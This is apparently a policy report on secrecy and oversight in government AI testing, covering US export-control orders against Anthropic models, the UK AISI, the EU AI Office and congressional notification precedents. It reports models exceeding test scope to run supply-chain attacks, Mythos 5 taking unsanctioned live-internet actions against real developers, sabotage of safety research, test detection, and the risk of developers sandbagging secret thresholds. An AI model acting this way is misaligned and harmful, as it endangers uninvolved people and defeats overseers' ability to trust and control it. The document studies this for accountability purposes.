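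The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Most of what is known about the evidence comes from the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that the order hurt. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials described only one jailbreak, and only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

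Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. It said that no tester had found one in Fable 5, but it expected that somebody eventually would. Its argument that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws relied on its own review of a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The government could have responded by publishing a comparison of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with dangerous details removed, but no such comparison is public.

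CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, as Transformer reported, and the jailbreak that prompted the order apparently reached the government from someone else. An outside report can reveal something that official testers missed, and officials would be right to act on it. To judge whether they acted sensibly, an outsider would need the jailbreak report, CAISI's results and a record of how officials weighed the two.

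The administration loosened the order in stages. About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another that dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Protect Democracy says the government called these organisations "trusted partners" and did not disclose their names or how it had chosen them. The framework meant to govern such choices did not yet exist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, had pressed Commerce to help reopen access, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

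### Why the courts had little to review

The legal basis was export-control law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in many cases, releases it to a foreigner in the United States. It can impose this requirement through a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Anthropic order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

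The letter's legal reasoning looks open to challenge. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, one of the rules the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit. Anthropic might have replied that the rules exempt software already in wide public circulation.

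A court would probably never have considered most of these questions. Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge review whether the agency had evidence for its decision and explained it properly. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from that review and from the requirement to announce new regulations and invite comments. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Both arguments are hard to win, and neither would ordinarily require the government to prove that its technical evidence was sound. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had argued the department exceeded its powers.

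Congress has an easier route under the 2018 Act, which makes information that Commerce obtains under it available to any committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or senior minority member asks. The provision probably covers what Anthropic told the department during the dispute, but it may not cover CAISI's test results, which came from voluntary agreements. No such request is publicly known.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

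The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for which no formal order is known. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company negotiated a private agreement to limit its newest models to partners that the government had vetted. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff has reason to think something is true but cannot yet prove it. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the model's public debut on 9 July.

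Neither side has published the agreement or the test results behind it, and no official has named a legal power that would have let the government insist. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the danger, or it may have seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and decided not to wait for a letter, or both.

Transformer says that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model. It also found that OpenAI's model card, the technical description published with the model, listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that OpenAI left out. Even so, the card gives the American public more information about British government tests of GPT-5.6 than about tests by their own government.

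An informal delay is harder to oversee than a formal one. Anthropic had a letter with a date, a sender and a legal citation, which lawyers could examine for flaws. OpenAI's delay seems to have come out of discussions, and a court has nothing to review if the company agreed to the limit and does not challenge it. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 cannot challenge it either, because they do not know what the two sides said.

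### The senators' letter

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August to object to both decisions, mainly on commercial grounds. They argued that some customers will choose Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off, if they think a "black-box" government process can make an American model unavailable overnight. MeriTalk quotes the senators as asking for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework", which they thought should be based on a statute.

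Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members can receive classified briefings. His signature suggests that any briefings had not answered the letter's basic questions, such as which agencies evaluate models, or at least that he wanted public answers. No reply is publicly known.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this work secret, the clearest being that attackers can use the results. Heron, the imaginary model, breaks into a test network one time in five. Suppose that network copies one that many hospitals use. If a report gave the score, the type of network and the method, a criminal gang would know which model to obtain and where to use it, possibly months before the hospitals had repaired the weakness. The NSA could also build classified tests from software flaws that its adversaries don't know about, and publishing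 the tasks would then reveal those flaws.

A known threshold is also easier to game. A developer that knew the tests and the threshold could train its model to do slightly worse on those tests while keeping it just as useful to hackers for other tasks. If the threshold were 60, for example, the government might see an unusual number of models scoring 58.

Third, the scheme is voluntary. A company hands over its most valuable product before launch, perhaps without safeguards, and the Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face probing questions about how they designed and trained it. If the government then published an embarrassing finding or leaked a trade secret, the company could decline the next test. The government would then know less about dangerous models, and the public would be no better informed. On this view, the tests depend on some secrecy. The Research Service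 adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers, which is a reason to limit who can read it.

### Replies to the case

These arguments apply to the benchmark, the threshold and some of the results, but much less to the framework, which the order does not classify and which by all accounts describes procedures. A hacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for a review or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research institute, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

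The danger from publishing results usually shrinks with time. Once the hospitals have repaired their networks, the report on Heron can come out with little risk. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy cites the episode as proof that prompt disclosure is possible. The example is helpful but imperfect, because OpenAI was describing an attack that had already happened, and a government test may reveal one that nobody has tried yet.

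Secrecy offers limited protection against gaming because the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers. The companies with the strongest motive to game the threshold are therefore among the few outsiders who may learn about it. Sharing can be justified, since a developer cannot fix a danger it doesn't know about. But the risk of gaming cannot justify a rule that excludes Congress's auditors while allowing these companies access.

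The fear that companies will leave is the hardest to dismiss, because nobody knows what they would do. The record so far is mildly reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed in the programme after the government published reports on their models in 2024. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was then disputing a process that had none of those qualities, so it may be less supportive when a transparent process produces a result it dislikes. Ropes & Gray also expects that companies will come to feel obliged to join voluntary schemes of this kind. After what happened in June, a company may well think that staying out is riskier than taking part.

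*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, mainly objects that none of the arguments for keeping results from the public justifies preventing independent experts from checking them in private. As Liu reads the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The federation proposes using independent assessors who already hold clearances, so that secret information would stay secret.

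Many agencies both write and apply rules, but the rules are normally published and a court can usually review the result. A secret threshold removes both protections. If Heron scored 62 against a threshold of 60, the director could exempt it by raising the threshold to 65, and the records would then show that Heron had correctly fallen below the threshold. The change might have an honest reason, such as a discovery that the test was too easy, but only someone who could see the old threshold, the new one and the date of the change could tell.

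## Government AI testing in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's AISI still publishes evaluations of new American models, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has not published a full report on one since 2024. AISI publishes by choice, because no statute sets out its duties. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate models since 2 August 2026, but the law also requires it to keep much of what it learns confidential.

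### AISI's place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded AISI in November 2023. No Act of Parliament established it, so ministers can reorganise or close it without passing a law. In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the science department that housed it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

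The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the effort to get the civil service using AI. A department that wants quick adoption has some reason to dislike alarming test results. There is no public evidence that the Cabinet Office has softened any, and AISI released some of its most alarming findings after the move.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI does not approve or ban models. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

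In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that access would continue but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

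Published comparisons of AISI's budget with CAISI's differ mainly in how they count CAISI's money. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million. That is nearly nine times CAISI's regular funding, a $10 million appropriation, and almost six times what CAISI can spend this year with its federal loan included. The British government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

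The money pays for roughly 100 employees, some of them from British intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express. AISI is especially close to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises on AISI's simulated networks. These ties give the testers expert help with hacking but also bring some of their work under the secrecy rules that protect intelligence agencies.

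### What AISI publishes

Since 2024, AISI's stated approach has been to publish selected results, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Its access agreements with developers are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may read a draft report or ask for changes.

AISI published its report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI measures hacking skill partly with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached 71.4 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also uses longer exercises, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

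GPT-5.5 completed that attack in two of ten attempts, the same success rate as the imaginary Heron. A test that stopped after three attempts could easily have missed the ability. Ten attempts were enough to detect it but too few to measure the success rate precisely.

In a separate report that month, AISI described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In one exercise, Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage 7 per cent of the time. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about these results because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

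The same problem affects AISI's September report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security test with a limited scope in a simulation. The model exceeded that scope and completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

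GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. The reply may have encouraged some attacks, but the model still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so the figures do not reflect the product that ordinary customers receive.

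In December AISI reported on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, because a true rate below about 78 per cent would produce that result less than one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

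AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models more access at the start than the testers intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders and was much smaller and simpler than most real ones. The result therefore shows that the models could get from a foothold to full control of a well-protected but unwatched network, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

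AISI discloses less when it reports on many models at once. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the report found that AISI's testers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a universal jailbreak. Raconteur's earlier *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations of named models, and 22 models that AISI had tested and reported on without naming them.

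Keeping a tested product anonymous can be sensible. The New York Times agreed not to name a chatbot that AISI's testers had tricked into explaining how to make a biological weapon. Naming it might have helped attackers, and AISI shares such findings with developers so that they can fix the flaws. But without the name, customers cannot avoid the product and the public cannot check whether the developer fixed it.

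### The July 2026 incident

AISI has also published accounts of its own failures, most fully after a hacking evaluation in July 2026 affected people outside the test. AISI ran two challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. Those nine were about one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in another test because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

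AISI's design contributed to the problem. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this choice quickly enough as models improved.

On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, AISI published a post saying it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that AISI used "cheating" to mean actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. The finding was a good reason to watch agents that had open internet access, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger.

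On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties.

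The account was public by 5 August, when the software developer Simon Willison linked to it. Willison (2026) wrote, more bluntly than AISI had, that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI did not say in its summary when the individuals involved, including the volunteer who refused the code, learned that they had been dealing with a government test.

AISI led the investigation itself and released a 35-page technical report. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the further analyses that AISI and Anthropic each published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 would continue an attack even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets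 were real people who had no part in the test.

When Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. This suggests that the model was a large part of the problem, and the finding is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product. However, neither AISI nor Anthropic is a disinterested investigator, because AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI planned a review with METR, which had no part in the test or the model.

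AISI disclosed its agents' activity voluntarily, and the people they approached needed that disclosure. Someone who suffers a loss through a department's negligence can sue the government under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, but only if they know the government was involved. The agents used false identities and hid the origin of their traffic, so without the disclosure the volunteer would probably have blamed an ordinary criminal. A government tester therefore owes third parties, at the very least, prompt and direct notice and help undoing any damage. It also owes them reasonable care beforehand, because they never agreed to take part.

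The government has since promised changes, mostly for other organisations. In October Narayan said that amendments to a cyber security bill would help to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that incident reporting was still under consideration. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* she adds that the duty might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services. The October Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents. If that unit investigates AISI, one part of government will be examining another, which is better than AISI examining itself but is not an independent inquiry.

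### Who can examine AISI

Parliament's select committees, small groups of members that scrutinise the government, can question AISI's leaders and ask for papers. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the government to list the models tested, summarise the findings and name any company that had refused access.

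Such committees have limited power over a reluctant government. Civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers, who decide what officials may disclose. Each committee usually oversees a particular department, so AISI's move brings it closer to the remit of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which ordinarily covers the Cabinet Office and has spent less time on AI.

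The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, has a stronger right to see records. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the NAO's head examine whether a department uses money economically, efficiently and effectively, and demand the documents reasonably needed to do so. The head serves a single ten-year term, which the government cannot end early without a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

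The NAO could use these powers to examine whether AISI's tests are good value, how AISI chooses models and whether it fixed the faults behind the July incident. The NAO is not allowed to question the merits of the government's policy objectives. Its auditors would need technical help to judge whether a test with ten attempts was adequate. The NAO's 2024 report on AI covered how departments use AI rather than how the government tests it.

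Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee seems well suited to review AISI's secret work because its members can see classified material. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives it oversight of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It can examine other government intelligence or security work only if a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister covers that work. The original memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before AISI was created.

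The committee can therefore ask GCHQ what the NCSC contributed to an AISI test, but it may have no right to ask AISI about the rest of the test. The prime minister could extend the committee's oversight to AISI by agreeing to add it to the memorandum. Even then, the committee generally cannot examine ongoing operations, ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove material from its reports on security grounds.

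Members of the public can request information from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers AISI because it covers the Cabinet Office. A department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if an answer would damage national security or commercial interests, or if a company could sue over a breach of confidence. The Information Commissioner can review the refusal and order disclosure, subject to appeal and, in some cases, a ministerial veto.

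AISI's link to GCHQ makes some of its records harder to obtain. The Act gives an absolute exemption to information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ, so the department does not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A request for AISI's correspondence with the NCSC about Zero Energy would therefore almost certainly fail, though a request for its notes on a biology test might have a reasonable chance.

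### The European Union's AI Office

Unlike AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill, the AI Office has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the company's documents are not enough to tell. It can also evaluate the most capable models for systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by sending the office a formal warning.

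The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission then sends the developer a request for access that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Access can include the model's source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's maker had a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €300 million.

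Outside evaluators in voluntary testing often have too little access and time, which can lead them to overstate a danger or miss one. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers promises them "appropriate" access without settling what that means. Article 92 should help because it lets the Commission specify the access it needs.

The public won't necessarily learn more under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluation findings, and Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. People can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation on public access, but it has exceptions for commercial interests, public security and investigations. AISI could publish more about individual models than the EU's AI Office, even though AISI has no statute and the AI Office has a detailed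 one.

Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court much more easily than outsiders can. The Commission must let a company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An outsider who thinks the Commission was too lenient must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, and a danger shared by everyone in Europe is unlikely to qualify.

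Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, which could include an unjustified refusal to release documents or a failure to follow proper procedure. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files but can only recommend a remedy. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, so the Commission cannot remove one for criticizing it.

The European Court of Auditors examines how the EU spends its money and can demand the records it needs. It could report on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff or pays too much for outside testing. Its 2024 report on the EU's AI policy dealt mainly with investment and coordination. The AI Act also requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's work by August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the member states, but the office is part of the Commission, so this will be a self-assessment.

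The European arrangement is more permanent than AISI because it is set out in a statute. Burnham abolished AISI's parent department, but the Commission cannot abolish the power to evaluate models in the same way, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law. The written limits also give a court or the Ombudsman a standard to apply, while anyone investigating AISI has to rely more on general law and AISI's own promises.

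The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, when warnings are most useful. If Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office would probably have had no power to demand access to it in September 2026. AISI can sometimes test models before release, but only while their developers, and in practice the White House, allow it.

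## How Congress is told about covert action and special access programmes

Executive Order 14409 does not require any official to tell Congress about AI tests, but several older laws require officials to tell at least some members about other secret work. Congress began demanding such notice after the press exposed intelligence abuses in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The main rules cover intelligence activities, including covert action, and the military's special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than their classification level alone requires.

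### What the intelligence committees must learn

Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Under the same statute, an activity can start without the committees' approval.

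The head of every agency "involved in intelligence activities" has a similar duty. They must report significant failures as well as plans, and supply the information either committee requests for its work. They may do so with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. But under another clause, they cannot cite the law as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. Together, the two clauses seem to let officials be careful about how they share a secret, but not keep it from the committees altogether.

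Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2017 directive *Congressional Notification*, each agency head decides which activities are significant enough for a written notice. The directive's examples include activities likely to have a major effect on national security, new ways of collecting intelligence, and major errors of analysis that affected policy. When in doubt, the agency should send the notice.

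The notice is due within 14 days of the agency head deciding that the activity is reportable, so an agency head who takes four months to decide can still meet the deadline. In a 2016 report, the House Intelligence Committee said it was "frustrated" with how inconsistently agencies handled these notices.

The rules are stricter for covert action, meaning government activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and disclose any plan to use outsiders. The U.S. Code bars agencies from spending money on a covert action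 without a finding.

A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute, and it generally cannot approve something that has already happened. Congress added the second limit after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a finding to cover an arms shipment to Iran that had already taken place.

### The Gang of Eight

The president normally reports a finding to both intelligence committees before the covert action starts. But the president can tell fewer people if this is essential to "meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". Nobody outside the executive branch has to agree that the circumstances are extraordinary. The finding then goes to the Gang of Eight: the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the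 Senate.

The president must give the eight members written reasons for restricting access to the finding. The president must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or renew the restriction by sending the eight members a new statement of reasons, which can be done repeatedly. The president must keep a record of which members received the finding and when.

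Congress added most of these conditions in October 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted to replace the Gang of Eight procedure, but the administration threatened a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010). The law still provides for cases in which the president gives Congress no advance notice. The president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute sets no specific deadline.

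Officials sometimes brief a smaller group, the Gang of Four, about sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert action. This group includes the four committee leaders but not the leaders of the two chambers. No statute provides for these briefings, but the committees have reportedly accepted them as a way to reduce leaks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Special access programmes

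The Defense Department notifies different committees about military special access programmes. Under a separate title of the U.S. Code, it may not start one until 30 days after notifying the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The same section provides for two annual reports. One describes each programme and gives its milestones and costs. The other justifies each new programme and identifies similar existing ones, which helps committees notice duplicate spending. According to a note in the code, the legal requirement for both reports ended on 31 December 2021, but the note does not list the 30-day rule among the requirements that ended.

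The defence secretary can leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee, at most twelve people counting the two appropriations subcommittees on defence. The waiver clause does not cover the 30-day rule, so the full committees should apparently still receive notice before a "waived" programme begins. The statute does not specify how much that notice must reveal.

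Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programmes, called controlled access programmes. An agency head must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers before creating one. The director of national intelligence must also brief them on every such programme at least twice a year.

The label an official chooses for a secret activity determines which members of Congress hear about it. The covert action rules do not apply to "traditional" military activities, which gives the Defense Department a reason to use that label. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the department claimed to be preparing for battle on "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". In 2018 Congress put secret military hacking in the traditional category, partly to free the military from the stricter covert action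 rules. The defence committees usually hear about such operations afterwards.

### What a notified member can do

A notified member can ask questions, and either intelligence committee can request documents. If the answers are unsatisfactory, Congress can deny funds for the activity, and the law then forbids intelligence agencies to spend money on it. Congress can also ban the activity or put conditions on it. However, a single member has to persuade many colleagues to use these powers, and a member of the Gang of Eight may have to do so without telling them what is wrong.

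Members of Congress usually cannot discuss secret programmes with outside experts, and after the most restricted briefings they may be unable to discuss them even with their own staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance programme in 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had raised concerns. A member briefed on a secret AI benchmark could easily be in the same position, since few politicians know how many attempts to break into a network a good test needs.

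Speaking publicly is also difficult. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but their own chamber can punish them for breaking its secrecy rules, and agencies may become more reluctant to share secrets. The Senate Intelligence Committee can seek to publish classified information over the president's objection, but it needs a vote of the full Senate.

### The CIA's interrogation programme

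After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. It interrogated some of them with methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The Justice Department approved the methods in August 2002, and the CIA used them that month on Abu Zubaydah, a suspected senior member of al-Qaeda.

The CIA briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on its interrogation programme in September 2002. The other members were not briefed until 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush told the public about the programme, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014). A list of briefings that the CIA (2009) compiled for Congress records one for the full House Intelligence Committee on the same day. That briefing is the twenty-third entry, so the CIA had been briefing Congress for years, but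 mostly only a few selected members.

Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, repeatedly asked for more information after his briefing, as the system intends. CIA officials knew he would leave the post in January 2003 and put off further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). The delay was easy because only four people were briefed, so the officials had to wait for only one chairman to leave.

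The president may not have known much more than Congress. The CIA prepared a briefing for Bush in August 2002, but White House aides told the agency that he would not receive it. The Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014) reports that the CIA's inspector general recommended in 2004 that the agency brief him, but Senate investigators found no record of him being briefed before 2006. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had approved the interrogation methods, so the lack of earlier records may reflect poor record-keeping as well as ignorance.

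Officials disagreed about which notification rules applied. Dennis Blair, who became director of national intelligence in 2009, told the Senate committee that the programme had not been covert action and that notification should not have been limited. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said it had been covert action, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. If Blair was right, the CIA should have told both full committees years earlier.

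If Hayden was right, today's stricter Gang of Eight rules would have helped only a little. The other committee members would have received a general description in September 2002, but the president could still have withheld the details for the next four years by sending eight renewed statements of reasons.

### The tapes and the Senate study

The CIA videotaped some of its interrogations in 2002. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, learned in a briefing in early 2003 that the agency planned to destroy the tapes. She wrote to the CIA's top lawyer, urging the agency to reconsider. Her letter was classified, so it put no public pressure on the agency.

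In autumn 2005 Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. His proposal led to renewed calls within the CIA to destroy its interrogation tapes, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, gave the order, and the CIA destroyed 92 tapes that November. He later said he wanted to protect officers whose faces appeared on them. A criminal investigation ended in 2010 without charges over the destruction.

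Around the same time, the Senate passed a bill on the treatment of detainees. On instructions from the vice president's office, the CIA briefed selected Republican senators about the programme. These senators were not on the intelligence committee, and most of the committee's members still had not been briefed. The administration was able to lobby the selected senators with secret information, while their colleagues did not have the facts to reply.

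The press revealed the destruction of the tapes in December 2007, and Senate staff began reading the cables between the secret prisons and CIA headquarters, the best remaining record of what the tapes had shown. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme. Its staff reviewed more than 6 million pages of CIA material, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The resulting classified report had 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). In December 2014 the committee published only a summary of about 500 pages.

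The study concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information about the interrogations to Congress, the White House, the Justice Department and its own inspector general. It found many inaccuracies even in the briefings that the full Senate committee eventually received. The CIA could meet a duty to brief the committee and still leave it misinformed. The staff discovered the inaccuracies only because they could compare what the CIA had told members with what its officers had written to one another at the time.

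To read those records, the staff had to work in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA had supplied. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the staff's side of the computer network, and the CIA's director apologised.

The CIA disputed much of the study in its formal 2013 response. It admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme and had made some inaccurate statements, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It also maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence, although it did not claim to know whether other methods would have produced the same information.

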